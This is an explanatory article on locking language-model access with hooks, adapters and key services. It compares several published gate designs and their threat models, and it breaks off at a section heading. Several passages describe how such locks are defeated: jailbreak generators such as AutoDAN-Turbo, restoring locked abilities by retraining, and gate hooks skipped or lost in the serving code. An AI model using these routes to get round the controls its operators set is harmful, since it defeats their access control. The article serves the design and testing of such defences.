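# What Locked AI Models Assume: Hooks, Adapter Files and Key Services

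## What is a gated model, and what is its gate meant to stop?

A gated model is a language model that an operator serves behind a software lock. Requests that carry the right key or come from an authorised client get the model's useful behaviour. Other requests get a refusal, a fixed blocking message or a deliberately limited answer. The gate is the mechanism that determines how each request is handled.

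Operators want gates for different reasons. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) considers organisations that train a model on private records, such as medical or legal files, and then find that it can reproduce names and addresses for anyone who asks the right question. Its gate reserves those details for requests with a key. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) considers a chatbot company that would like to sell mathematics or coding as separate paid features. The word "gated" also describes models whose download page asks users to accept a licence first. Those models are not the subject here, because once users accept, they have the files and no gate remains.

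The gate controls access to the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and make up nearly all of the model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 GB. Anyone who has all of a model's weights in readable form can run it with free software.

### One request, from the user to the answer

Suppose a company wants an assistant that writes database queries. It downloads Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, as its base model. It then trains an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. The manual for vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, uses this pairing as its example in the chapter *LoRA Adapters*.

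A user's program sends a request over the network with a prompt, the name of a model and usually an API key, which is a password for programs. A proxy may inspect the request first. Then the API server, which handles requests from outside, checks the key. Red Hat's packaged version of the vLLM server returns error 401 if the key is missing and error 403 if it is wrong.

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes what happens next. The API server splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number) and passes them to the least busy copy of the inference engine, the part that does the arithmetic. The request waits in a queue there until a scheduler picks it for the next step. In each step, the engine runs a forward pass, sending the tokens through the model's layers, each of which multiplies its input by its own weights. The last layer outputs a row of numbers called the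 hidden state. A final matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the engine uses these scores to pick a token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the pass until it reaches a length limit or picks a token that marks the end. The server then turns the tokens back into text and returns the answer.

All the software along this path, including any plugins and caches, is the serving stack. The weights are only data that it loads.

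The serving stack can also contain hooks. PyTorch, the library that vLLM and many similar programs are built on, lets a programmer attach a function to a layer so that it runs on every pass. One kind of hook, documented in PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_pre_hook*, runs just before a layer does its work and can replace the layer's input. Attaching it returns a handle that the program can use to remove it. Hooks are code, and a file of weights does not include them. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) builds a lock from such a hook, which scrambles the hidden state just before the final scoring unless the request has the right key.

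### Why an adapter is small and separable

The adapter in the example is of the type called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A layer's weights form a matrix W with d rows and k columns. Ordinary further training may change every entry of it. Hu and colleagues freeze W and train only a correction:

W′ = W + BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix with d rows and r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows and k columns, and r is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. But B and A together have only r × (d + k) numbers, while W has d × k. In GPT-3 both d and k are 12,288, so one full matrix holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues corrected only two matrices in each attention block and left the rest of the model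 unchanged, which shrank the file they had to store from 350 GB to 35 MB.

The adapter can be separated from the base model because a layer with base weights W and adapter BA computes Wx + BAx for an input x. A server can keep one copy of W in memory and add the second term only for requests that use the adapter. It can also store the sum W + BA and recover W later by subtracting BA. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 need about 354 GB as adapters with a shared base model, and 35 TB as full copies. In vLLM, a user selects an adapter by putting its name in the request where the model's name would go, and the base model stays on the same list of available models.

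Shaaban and Elmahallawy count this as a security advantage, because the sensitive knowledge is in the adapter files, which an operator can guard. But if the base model is public, a thief only has to steal one small file.

### Four places where a lock can sit

The simplest place for the lock is in front of the model, as an authorisation check like the API key above. It works only while an outsider has neither a credential that the check accepts nor another path to the engine. vLLM's *Security* guide explains that the API-key option covers addresses beginning with /v1, /v2 or /inference, but that other addresses on the same server need no key, and one of them leads to the same inference functions. The guide recommends a reverse proxy that admits an explicit list of addresses and blocks the rest. The check can also fail on the covered addresses. NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US vulnerability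 database, describes a flaw that let requests through without the key until version 0.22.0.

A lock can also be a hook, which is code that runs inside the forward pass, as in K-OTG. The key check is then part of the model's computation, so a request that bypasses the API server still goes through it. This works only if an outsider lacks the key and cannot run the same weights without the hook.

The third option is to train the lock into the weights. Researchers have built password-locked models, which are trained to answer properly when the prompt contains a password and to answer badly or refuse when it does not. He and colleagues review four such designs, two meant to hide dangerous abilities and two to guard paid ones. Unlike a hook, this lock stays with the model when it is copied. But He and colleagues also point to earlier findings that an attacker with the weights can restore the locked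 ability through further training, and they warn that such an attacker can extract the password. So the lock works only if the outsider lacks the password and, in practice, the weights as well.

Finally, the owner can withhold some of the model's weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a design in which owners pick a small set of especially influential weights, record their positions and values, and set them to zero in the copy they release. That record is the key, and writing the values back restores the model. Encryption instead makes the whole file unreadable without a decryption key. A key service, which stores keys and controls access to them, can release the decryption key only to approved machines or to a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that should hide its contents even from the machine's owner. Both methods assume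 that an outsider lacks the missing weights or the decryption key and has no practical way to reconstruct what is missing.

More can be proved about encryption than about the other three. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its survey of attacks on machine learning that developers mostly adopt defences in this field because they seem to work, without the formal guarantees that cryptography can often give. Trained-in refusals lack such guarantees, as does the claim that nobody with few resources can retrain a model that is missing a few important weights.

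Real designs put the gate in more than one of these places. The lock designed by He and colleagues has an access control module in front of the model, which looks up what a client has paid for, and adapters trained to make the model refuse everything else. K-OTG combines a hook with an adapter trained to output a blocking message when the key is absent.

### Access control and secrecy of the weights

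A gate performs access control. The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary*, which US agencies use for classified systems, defines this as "the process of granting or denying specific requests". An older NIST definition, which the archival research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, is stricter because it requires "mediating every attempt by a user to access a resource in the system". A locked model's gate cannot do this if a copy of the model runs on someone else's computer, because attempts to use that copy never reach the gate.

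Weights are secret if no outsider has them in readable form, whether or not the model is gated. An operator can gate a model whose weights are public, for example by putting a freely downloadable model behind an API key, which controls access only to the operator's own server. An operator can also keep weights secret without a gate, by encrypting them on disk but leaving the server open to the internet, so that anyone can use the model.

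Khan says K-OTG provides "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content". Wang and colleagues argue that trusted hardware protects the place where a model runs but cannot control a working copy that has left it. They therefore make the copy itself defective, though they note that their "key" controls usage and is not a cryptographic key.

### Threat models, and four attackers

Security engineers judge a defense against a threat model, which lists what the designers want to protect, from whom, what access the attacker starts with, and what the designers assume. In K-OTG, Khan wants to protect the model's usefulness, so that people without a key get nothing of value from it. The attacker can send any prompt but does not have the server secret, which the server uses to derive a fresh scrambling for each request. Khan assumes that the hook is present and cannot be bypassed, that a trusted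 service handles the keys, and that the server secret stays secret. Khan also concedes that an intruder with file access can steal the adapter, and leaves that problem to the operator.

AdaLoc makes nearly the opposite assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a complete copy of the locked weights, knows the model's architecture, and can retrain it, prune it or attach adapters to it using some suitable data. They also assume that the key store and the hardware protecting it are secure. Neither lock can replace the other, because a stolen file does not include K-OTG's hook, and AdaLoc cannot tell one prompt from another once the missing numbers are restored.

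NIST sorts attackers by their goals, what they know, and what they can do, from sending queries to changing the model or the source code. It treats break-ins to the surrounding computer systems as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. That division suits locked models poorly, because finding the adapter in a badly configured storage bucket defeats the lock as thoroughly as finding a clever prompt. Four types of attacker cover both cases. They differ in access, and one person can fit several types at once, as a system administrator often does.

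The request sender can reach the service only over the network, but Shaaban and Elmahallawy assume this attacker can send many queries, adjust each one based on the last answer, and use background facts about the people in the training data. In the hardest case that He and colleagues consider, the attacker even has a private copy of the locked model on which to test prompts before sending them to the real one.

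The file reader is an attacker who can read files, such as those in a backup, on a shared disk or in the folder from which the server loads its adapters, but cannot change anything. Weights are a good target for this attacker because they are files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with research know-how, which is scattered over documents, code and people's heads and cannot be isolated as a single digital object. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which summarizes an earlier RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, available to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

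The software changer can alter the serving stack, for example by installing a plugin, editing the configuration or replacing a library. The vLLM developers tell operators to treat plugins that add web addresses as part of the server's trusted code, because such a plugin can take over one of the server's own addresses without warning. This attacker need not be hostile, since an engineer who upgrades the server and forgets to reinstall a hook has the same effect on the lock.

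The last case is the insider or valid key holder, whom the gate lets through because it works as designed. Someone who steals a key is in the same position until the operator revokes it. In Shaaban and Elmahallawy's design, the operator revokes a key by replacing the key token and refitting the small routing module, without retraining the base model or the adapters. They leave the authorised insider out of scope because misuse by such a person looks the same as legitimate use. The design by He and colleagues uses the provider's own login instead of passwords, so customers have no passwords to share, though a customer can presumably still lend out an account. Khan does not claim to stop a key holder who trains another model on the gated model's answers, and suggests rate limits, watermarks and usage policies for that case.

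## How do published gates work, and what does each take for granted?

A gate must decide whether a request is authorised and make the model less useful if it is not. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) sorts existing designs into passwords in the prompt, separate components such as adapters, and single sets of weights that hold several recoverable behaviours. Designs can fall into more than one category. K-OTG and key-token routing, for example, both use adapters and can read a key from the prompt. Feature-locking adapters work without a key.

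### K-OTG: training an adapter to answer or to block

K-OTG has three roles, for general questions, code and mathematics, and each has its own role key, an ordinary string of text. As Khan describes it, a script sorts the training examples into roles by searching them for keywords, and puts any it does not recognise under general questions. It then writes out every example twice. The first copy contains the role key, the user's question and the real answer, in that order. The second has no key, and a short blocking marker replaces the answer. If the question asks for the derivative of x² + 3x, the first copy ends with 2x + 3 and the second with the marker.

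Khan trains a LoRA adapter on both copies to predict the next token, with no extra term in the objective to enforce the lock. The adapter learns to continue text with an answer if there is a key at the front, and with the marker if there isn't. Khan doesn't register the keys as new tokens, because they would then be listed in the files of the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). The tokenizer breaks each key into word pieces it already has.

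Once the model is in service, the server needs the role of each request, and Khan describes two ways to supply it. With service gating, the service in front of the model identifies the user and passes the role along with the request. With a text key, a hook scans the prompt's token numbers for the exact sequence that one of the role keys produces, and a match anywhere in the prompt counts. Khan recommends service gating. A text key is part of the prompt, so any log or cache that stores prompts also stores the key. Service gating avoids this, but the engine accepts whatever role it receives, so anyone who can write to the role field can choose a role.

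### K-OTG: scrambling the hidden state

Another hook runs just before the output layer, the final matrix that scores the tokens. It multiplies the hidden state, which is a row of numbers, by a matrix T:

T = P · S · H(v₁) · H(v₂) · H(v₃)

P reorders the numbers in the row, and S flips the signs of some of them. Each H(v) is a Householder reflection, I − 2vvᵀ, which mirrors the row in the plane perpendicular to the unit vector v. None of these steps changes the row's length, and anyone who knows the order, the signs and the vectors can undo them exactly.

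Suppose a hidden state has four numbers, (3, 1, −2, 5). Moving the last number to the front gives (5, 3, 1, −2), and flipping the second and fourth signs gives (5, −3, 1, 2). With v = (½, ½, ½, ½), a reflection subtracts the same amount from every number, here 2.5, which leaves (2.5, −5.5, −1.5, −0.5). The output layer expects the original four numbers, so it computes meaningless scores from these. Reflecting again with the same v, flipping the same two signs and then moving the first number back to the end recovers the original.

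The server draws a new T for every request because, according to Khan, an attacker would find a fixed transform easier to invert. It picks a nonce, a random value that it uses only once, and feeds the role, the nonce and the server secret into HMAC-SHA256. This standard function mixes a secret and a message into a 256-bit string that nobody without the secret can predict. The string seeds a random number generator, which produces the order, the signs and the three vectors. The same inputs always give the same T, so the server can recompute it instead of storing it.

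For an authorised request, Khan's formula multiplies the hidden state by the inverse, T⁻¹. On its own, this would scramble an ordinary hidden state just as T does. The correctness argument in Khan's supplement multiplies T⁻¹ by T to get the identity matrix, so the server must also apply T at some point before the inverse, though the formulas do not show where. The two steps cancel, and the output layer receives the same hidden state that the model and adapter would have produced with no hook installed. If the hook goes missing, any request therefore gets the same result as an authorised one.

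In training, Khan runs requests without a key through the model with a fixed public transform in place of T, and the model learns to print the marker from scrambled states. In production, the server returns the marker for these requests without running the model. For authorised requests, the server forbids the marker's spellings so that users never get the marker by accident.

The detailed version of Khan's serving algorithm takes the shortcut only when a request has neither a role nor a key. A request with a made-up key would still reach the model, where the hook would find no match and scramble the hidden state. An operator who builds K-OTG should therefore check that the key is valid, not just present, before the model runs.

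### What Khan measured

Khan tested the lock on two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, with about 20 items per task so that the whole suite could run within an hour on one graphics card. In XSum, the model summarizes news articles, and ROUGE-L measures how much the wording of each summary overlaps with a reference summary. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A value of 25 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

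| | Llama, unmodified | Llama, locked, with key | Qwen, unmodified | Qwen, locked, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.059 | 0.257 | 0.065 | 0.265 |
| GSM8K problems (share correct) | 0.944 | 0.667 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| WikiText-2 (perplexity, lower is better) | 25.92 | 31.13 | 24.50 | 29.80 |
| Speed (tokens per second) | 23.3 | 13.7 | 26.5 | 16.0 |

The first three rows compare an unmodified model with one that has both a new adapter and a lock, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. The adapter probably causes most of the differences, since the scrambling cancels out for authorised users. Khan checked the cancellation by running six prompts with five different nonces each, and the outputs were identical every time.

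Llama's GSM8K score fell from 0.944 to 0.667, but the test used very few problems. The scores can't come from 20 problems, because they would then be multiples of 0.05. They match 17 and 12 correct answers out of 18. A model that gets 17 of 18 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 73% to more than 99%, and for 12 of 18 the range is about 41% to 87%. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. The drop may be real, but there are too few problems to tell. The same is true of Qwen's slight improvement, which is a difference of one problem.

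Small samples are more useful for showing that a mechanism works at all. Without a key, both models scored zero on the summaries and the word problems, which is guaranteed when the server returns a fixed marker. Khan also found no blocking markers in the answers to six authorised prompts, but that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

Without a key, perplexity was 1.25 million for Llama and 988,000 for Qwen. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would score about 128,000. The scrambled Llama did about ten times worse, so it was often confident about the wrong token. But Khan measured this with the fixed public transform, on a path that a keyless user in production never reaches. The result shows that the output layer can't use scrambled hidden states, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to unscramble them.

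Khan's unlock matrices test whether one role's key unlocks another role. Each cell gives the share of prompts that got a real, suitable answer with a given key. Across the two models, the share was 91% to 96% with the right key and at most 10% with another role's key. On Llama, for example, the code key unlocked 8% of the mathematics prompts. These shares cannot come from 20 prompts either, and Khan does not state how many there were. The training set has no example that pairs one role's key with another role's question, so the adapter was not trained to refuse in that case. The separation between roles could come from a mismatch between the transforms or from behaviour the adapter learned in training, and Khan's tests do not distinguish the two.

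Yan (2026) shows in *SpanKey* why wrong keys need a separate test. SpanKey is a gate for image classifiers that adds a secret vector, the key, to the activations in the middle of a network. Yan trains the basic version only on correct keys. A network that classified handwritten digits reached 99.30% accuracy with the correct key, 99.17% with a wrong one and 99.28% with none, so the key made almost no difference, an effect Yan calls key absorption. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, a wrong key cut accuracy to 31.7%, but leaving the key out gave 84.4%, the same as the correct key. An operator who tested only wrong keys would have missed this failure. K-OTG does train on requests without a key, which should help, but Khan reports no test with made-up keys. Yan's table comparing K-OTG with other gates covers their descriptions, not their performance.

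The lock also made both models about 40% slower. In theory the scrambling takes little compute compared with the rest of the forward pass. Khan attributes the slowdown to running the scrambling row by row in Python and expects compiled code to reduce it.

### What K-OTG takes for granted

Khan states the conditions explicitly, and the most demanding is that "the hook is present and cannot be bypassed in the serving stack". Code around the model does nearly everything that separates authorised requests from others, including the key check, the early return and the scrambling. The weights contribute only the adapter's trained tendency to print the marker.

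Khan also relies on a trusted service layer for the role keys and on a protected server secret. Anyone who has a role key can unlock the model. The server secret only determines the transforms, so a thief who has it and can see scrambled output can undo the scrambling for any nonce they know. The thief can't learn the role keys from the secret, because they are separate strings. Khan advises operators to replace keys and seeds after a leak.

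Khan relies on the operator's ordinary security to prevent theft of the adapter files and to keep the hook in place. The paper also calls for larger benchmarks and for dedicated red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the lock. So far, the evidence shows only that K-OTG opens and closes as designed when nobody is attacking it.

### Key-token routing: a key that selects an adapter

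Two very different designs are named LOCKET, one by Shaaban and Elmahallawy and the other by He and colleagues. Shaaban and Elmahallawy's design, key-token routing, never refuses to answer. Users with a key get a model that has learned private details, and everyone else gets a model trained on text with those details removed.

The operator uses software to make a copy of the private training text with names, dates and similar details masked. The operator then trains a revealing adapter on the original text and a sanitising adapter on the masked copy, leaving the base model unchanged. Each adapter trains on 5,000 examples in the main experiments. Instead of masking, or in addition to it, the operator can train the sanitising adapter with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training and limits how much any single record can influence the result.

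The key is a random string of 20 letters and digits, with about 119 bits of randomness. Shaaban and Elmahallawy calculate that a billion guesses would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁸⁹. Unlike Khan, they register the key as a single token, which is missing from the public tokenizer and appears only in a private copy that the operator has to guard. To create the token's embedding (the row of numbers that represents it inside the model), they hash the key with MD5, an old hash function, and use part of the result to seed a random number generator.

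They argue that the shortened hash makes it infeasible to recover the key from its embedding. But shortening the hash also caps the number of possible embeddings at the number of possible seeds, however long the key is. So the 119 bits measure how hard it is to guess the key through the API, not how hard it is to break the gate by feeding embeddings directly into the model.

Each request passes through the model twice. In the first pass, all adapters are off, and the prompt has the key as its first token, right after the marker that begins every sequence. A small neural network, the router, reads the hidden state at that position and gives each adapter a probability. The server picks the most likely adapter, deletes the key from the prompt, and runs the model again with that adapter to produce the answer. If the key is missing or wrong, the router should pick the sanitising adapter. The operator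 can also set a minimum confidence, and the server always uses the sanitising adapter when the router's confidence is below it.

Reading only the first position protects the router from clever prompts. In these models, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so nothing a user writes after the key can influence the router. This follows from the architecture, regardless of how well the router is trained.

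The key works only as the first token of the prompt. If the server puts a system prompt in front of it, the request gets the sanitising adapter. The gate therefore fails closed, meaning an authorised user loses access but no private details leak. The design also depends on only authorised people controlling the first token. If a company's chat program adds the key to every prompt automatically, everyone who can open the program has authorised access.

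### How well does the routing work?

Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested the router on Llama 3.2 1B with 3,922 prompts, and it chose the intended adapter every time. The prompts included jailbreak attempts, texts in other languages, genuine keys in the wrong place, and keys with a character missing or a Latin letter replaced by an identical-looking Cyrillic one. The router's inputs were less varied than this suggests, because it reads only the first position. Attaching the same key to 253 different texts gives it the same input 253 times. Only the prompts without a key, which begin with many different tokens, add much variety. The test is a good check that the software does what the architecture implies.

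Shaaban and Elmahallawy's other test is stronger. They put each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary in the first position, and only the key token unlocked the revealing adapter. The router assigned every other token to the sanitising adapter with a probability of at least 0.993. They had used earlier sweeps to find tokens that came close to fooling the router and had added these to its training data, so some of the tested tokens were not new to it, but the test covers every possible first token. They run the sweep as a release check for every gate, which makes sense because the result holds only for the model, router and tokenizer that they tested.

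Correct routing protects the private details only if an attacker cannot recover them from the sanitising adapter. To test this, Shaaban and Elmahallawy removed a person's name from sentences in the training data and had an attacker pick, from 50 candidates, the name to which the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing succeeds 2% of the time. The results on legal cases from the European Court of Human Rights were as follows.

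| Model | Correct key | Wrong key or none |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.6% | 7.5% |

The gate makes a large difference, but the attacker without a key still does several times better than chance. Some of that may be ordinary inference from the surrounding text. In a set of Enron emails, the attacker without a key identified the right organisation one time in three. This attack is also more powerful than the stated threat model allows, because it needs the model's probabilities and the attacker in the threat model sees only text and response times.

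Attackers who generated text and looked for private details did much worse. After 15,000 samples from Llama 3.2 1B, they had recovered 46 genuine details with the key and three without it, and the gap widened with more samples.

How much leaks without a key depends on how the operator trained the sanitising adapter. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular legal document had been in the training set, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack scored 0.689 against the revealing adapter. It still scored 0.628 against a sanitising adapter that relied on masking alone, because that adapter had trained on the same documents with only names and similar details removed. When the sanitising adapter was trained with differential privacy, the score fell to 0.503. Masking is not enough for an operator who needs to hide whose records were in the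 training data.

If the server processes only the start of the prompt, the router pass takes about 18 milliseconds on the 1B model. This adds less than 4% to the total response time but makes up nearly half of the wait for the first token. Users without a key also get a weaker model for this kind of text, with a perplexity of 11.0 on the legal cases, compared with 5.9 for users with a key.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy assume that outsiders have neither the weights nor the adapters, and that the key and the private tokenizer stay secret. They add that someone with the model's weights would learn nothing about the key, but a thief with the revealing adapter would not need the key. They call the router the single point of enforcement, and leave open whether attackers could defeat it by systematically searching its inputs, spreading an attempt over several turns of a conversation, or working out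 the key from the model's behaviour.

### SecureGate

*SecureGate* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses the same kind of router for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each organisation trains its own sanitising and revealing adapters but sends only the sanitising one to a central server, which combines it with the others and sends the result back. The revealing adapter and the router never leave the organisation.

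The attacker here may be the central server, which follows the rules but inspects what it receives, one of the partner organisations, or someone listening in on their traffic. In a test with ten organisations and 50 candidate names, the attacker picked the right name between 22% and 36% of the time with the key, and on average 4.2% of the time without it. The router pass took longer here, adding 197 milliseconds to the second and a half or so needed for the answer. Shaaban and Elmahallawy acknowledge that the design's security depends on keeping the key tokens secret and unique, and suggest stronger cryptographic versions as future work.

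### Feature-locking adapters: taking abilities away

He et al. start with a base model that has every feature unlocked, then train one adapter per feature to make the model refuse requests for that feature, such as mathematics. When a client logs in, the access control module merges the adapters for every feature the client has not paid for and attaches the result to the base model. Because the server combines adapters as needed, N features require only N adapters. Training a separate model for every possible combination would require 2ᴺ − 1 models, or 255 for eight features. A feature stays unlocked if its adapter fails to attach, because the base model can already perform it.

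He and colleagues train an adapter on questions about the locked subject, rewarding a fixed refusal and penalising the correct answer. Before each update, an algorithm looks for a small change to the model's internal activations that would make a correct answer as likely as possible, then trains the adapter to refuse despite that change. The idea is that an adapter that still refuses under the worst such change should also resist jailbreak prompts that nobody has thought of yet. A second part of the training objective keeps the model's behaviour in general conversation close to the original, so that the refusals do not spread to other topics.

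The adapters all push the model towards refusal, so when He and colleagues added several together without scaling them, the model refused everything, and in some cases answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". They therefore limit the strength of the merged adapter in each layer, measured by its spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any input. The limit is the norm of the strongest single adapter multiplied by a factor τ, which they choose by testing and which is usually below 1. For example, if two adapters have norms of 2 and 3, their sum has a norm of 4.5, and τ is 0.8, then the limit is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the server multiplies the merged adapter by 2.4 / 4.5, or about 0.53.

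With this limit, the locks worked as intended in nearly every test with up to four features. On DeepSeek-7B-Math, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a coding model, scores on locked features fell to zero, and scores on unlocked features stayed within seven percentage points of the original. The largest drops in unlocked scores came from overlap between features. For example, locking general knowledge also lowered mathematics scores, because some general-knowledge questions are about mathematics.

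Locking worked less well with more features. With six or seven locked, the model still answered some locked questions, such as 12% of the history questions, compared with 54% before locking. With seven locked, its score on philosophy, the only feature left unlocked, fell from 49% to 34%.

He and colleagues then attacked their adapter lock and a password lock with four automated methods that generate jailbreak prompts. The most effective, AutoDAN-Turbo, develops and refines its own strategies. When mathematics was locked on DeepSeek-7B-Math, AutoDAN-Turbo got past the password lock on 95% of the questions and past the adapter on 5%. No attack got past an adapter on more than 5% of the questions in any test.

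He and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase such as "sorry" or "unable", without checking whether the answer is correct. This could exaggerate the successes, or miss an answer that begins with an apology and then solves the problem. They also attacked only models with a single locked feature, arguing that a prompt that beats one lock would also beat it in combination with others. They did not test whether merging, which weakens the adapters, makes them easier to beat.

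An attack success rate of 5% is probably acceptable for a paid feature, since few customers will send 20 elaborate prompts to get one free answer. It would be much too high for a dangerous ability, although He and colleagues suggest using their method for that too. They expect stronger attacks to appear and say operators can retrain the adapters in response.

Attaching an adapter takes about a second, once per session, and He and colleagues measured no effect on answer speed afterward. They assume that the provider can reliably identify its clients and that clients can only send prompts and read answers. The second assumption is essential because a client who could retrain the model could restore a locked feature.

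### Comparing the threat models

K-OTG, key-token routing and feature-locking adapters all assume that the attacker is outside the server, whereas AdaLoc assumes that the attacker already has the locked weights. SecureGate counts the central server among its possible attackers. Khan's attacker can only send prompts. Shaaban and Elmahallawy's attacker also has background knowledge about the people in the data and, in SecureGate, access to the updates that partner organisations exchange. The attacker considered by He and colleagues can practise on a private copy of the locked model, which is the most demanding test of prompts among the four, but cannot change the copy that the provider runs.

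| Design | Attacker considered | What must stay secret | Declared out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-OTG | Sends any prompt, but has no role key or server secret | Role keys and the server secret, plus the adapter file, which the operator has to guard | Secrecy of the content; key holders who train another model on the answers |
| Key-token routing | Sends many prompts, adapts them to the answers, and may know facts about people in the training data | The key, the private tokenizer and the revealing adapter | Misuse by authorised insiders; use of a stolen key before the operator revokes it |
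| SecureGate | A curious central server, curious partner organisations, or an eavesdropper | Each organisation's key tokens, its revealing adapter and its raw data | Attackers with direct access to the raw data |
| Feature-locking adapters | A client who wants an unpaid feature, and may practise on a private copy of the locked model | No model key; the clients' logins and control of the running model | Clients who can retrain the running model |

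## What is left of the lock when the gate does not run?

If K-OTG's hook does not run, a request with a role key should get the same answer an authorised user gets from the locked server. This is an inference, because Khan never runs the trained model without its hook, but the paper's algebra and one of its experiments support it. For a request without a key, the only remaining protection is the adapter's training to print the blocking marker, and that behaviour may depend on the hook.

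### Why the hook changes nothing for authorised users

Without a hook, the model computes its scores as hWᵀ + b, where h is the hidden state, W holds the output layer's weights, and b is a fixed offset. In Khan's main formula for authorised requests, hT⁻¹ replaces h, where T is the random transform for that request.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the output layer uses the first as the score for token A and the second as the score for token B. The state (3, 1) favours A. If T swaps the two numbers and then flips the sign of the first, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which favours B, so the model picks the wrong token. The inverse of T flips the sign back and swaps the numbers again, which restores (3, 1).

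If the server applied only the inverse, as in the main formula, (3, 1) would become (1, −3). That still favours A, but only by luck. For the next request T might be a plain swap, and its inverse would turn (3, 1) into (1, 3), which favours B. The same prompt would then get different answers depending on the nonce. But in Khan's test, the answers to all six prompts stayed the same under five different nonces. The server must therefore apply T before its inverse, as the proof in Khan's supplement assumes, and the scores are

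hTT⁻¹Wᵀ + b = hWᵀ + b

T cancels, so the right-hand side is the formula for a model with no hook. In the two-number example, scrambling the state and then applying the correct inverse gives (3, 1), the same result as leaving the state alone.

Training cannot adapt the weights to produce scrambled states that only the right inverse can repair, because the server derives T from a random nonce that does not exist until the request arrives. Fresh transforms make the scrambling harder to invert, but they also guarantee that the stored weights work unscrambled. Khan describes fixed transforms only as a debugging mode.

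The inference could still be wrong if Khan's code does something that the paper does not describe. Running the trained model with the hook removed and comparing the answers would test this. Repeating the nonce test would not help. Without a hook, there is no transform for the nonce to change, so an engineer who used that test as a routine health check would see a perfect score on an unlocked server.

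### What the adapter still does

If both the hook and the server's early return for keyless requests are missing, the adapter still has its training. It answers after a role key. Khan trained it to produce the blocking marker when there is no key, but did so with the fixed public transform between the hidden state and the output layer. Training therefore rewarded hidden states that give the marker after the transform.

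In the two-number example, let B be the marker and the public transform be the same swap and sign flip as before. The model has to produce (3, 0) for the output layer to receive (0, 3), which clearly favours B. Without the transform, the output layer receives (3, 0) and picks A, so the refusal comes out as a different token.

A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, and the marker takes several tokens to write, so the outcome is harder to predict. The model might print nonsense, or it might recover after a few odd tokens and answer the question, since the base model is able to. Khan's results do not show which would happen, so an operator should test the marker with the hook removed before counting it as a second line of defence.

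Under service gating, which Khan recommends, only the code around the model can treat authorised and unauthorised users differently. The service passes the user's role alongside the request, and the serving algorithm adds no key to the prompt. If an authorised user and an unauthorised one type the same question, the model therefore receives the same tokens and, with the same weights, computes the same hidden states. Khan does not explain how an adapter that learned to answer only after a key can answer the authorised user without one.

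The result is different for key-token routing, where the private details are in the revealing adapter. If the server loses its router and falls back on the sanitising adapter, the details are protected as well as usual. Falling back on the plain base model doesn't reveal them either, because it never contained them. But if the fallback is the revealing adapter, everyone gets the private details, so the operator should choose the default deliberately. Feature-locking adapters have no safe fallback of this kind, because the base model can already do everything that the adapters block.

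### How a hook goes missing by accident

Every PyTorch layer has a function named forward that does the arithmetic. A program is supposed to call the layer itself, which runs both forward and any attached hooks. PyTorch's *Module*, the reference page for layers, warns that calling forward directly "silently ignores" the hooks. An engineer writing a faster generation loop can easily make this mistake. The answers to authorised test prompts will look normal, because they are the same with and without the hook.

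Moving the model to another program also loses the hook. Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, recommends saving a model as a state dictionary, a table that maps each layer to its learned numbers. The table also includes registered buffers, which are stored numbers that the model uses but does not learn. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) gives the same account and adds that a developer can exclude a buffer by marking it as non-persistent. Hooks have no entry, so when a fresh program loads the file, PyTorch finds nothing missing and reports that all keys (the names of the stored numbers) matched. Inkawhich describes the alternative, saving the whole model object, as fragile because the file records a path to the model's code and can break when someone reorganises the folders.

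Operators can use this behaviour to detect a missing gate by building the gate as a layer of the model instead of a hook. Giving that layer a small persistent buffer adds an entry for the gate to the saved file. By default, PyTorch requires the names in the file to match the names in the program exactly, so loading the file into a program without the gate layer raises an error. This only catches accidental omissions, because anyone can switch off strict matching or delete the entry. Serving engines that load weights with their own code need their own version of the check.

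### Compilers and recorded computations

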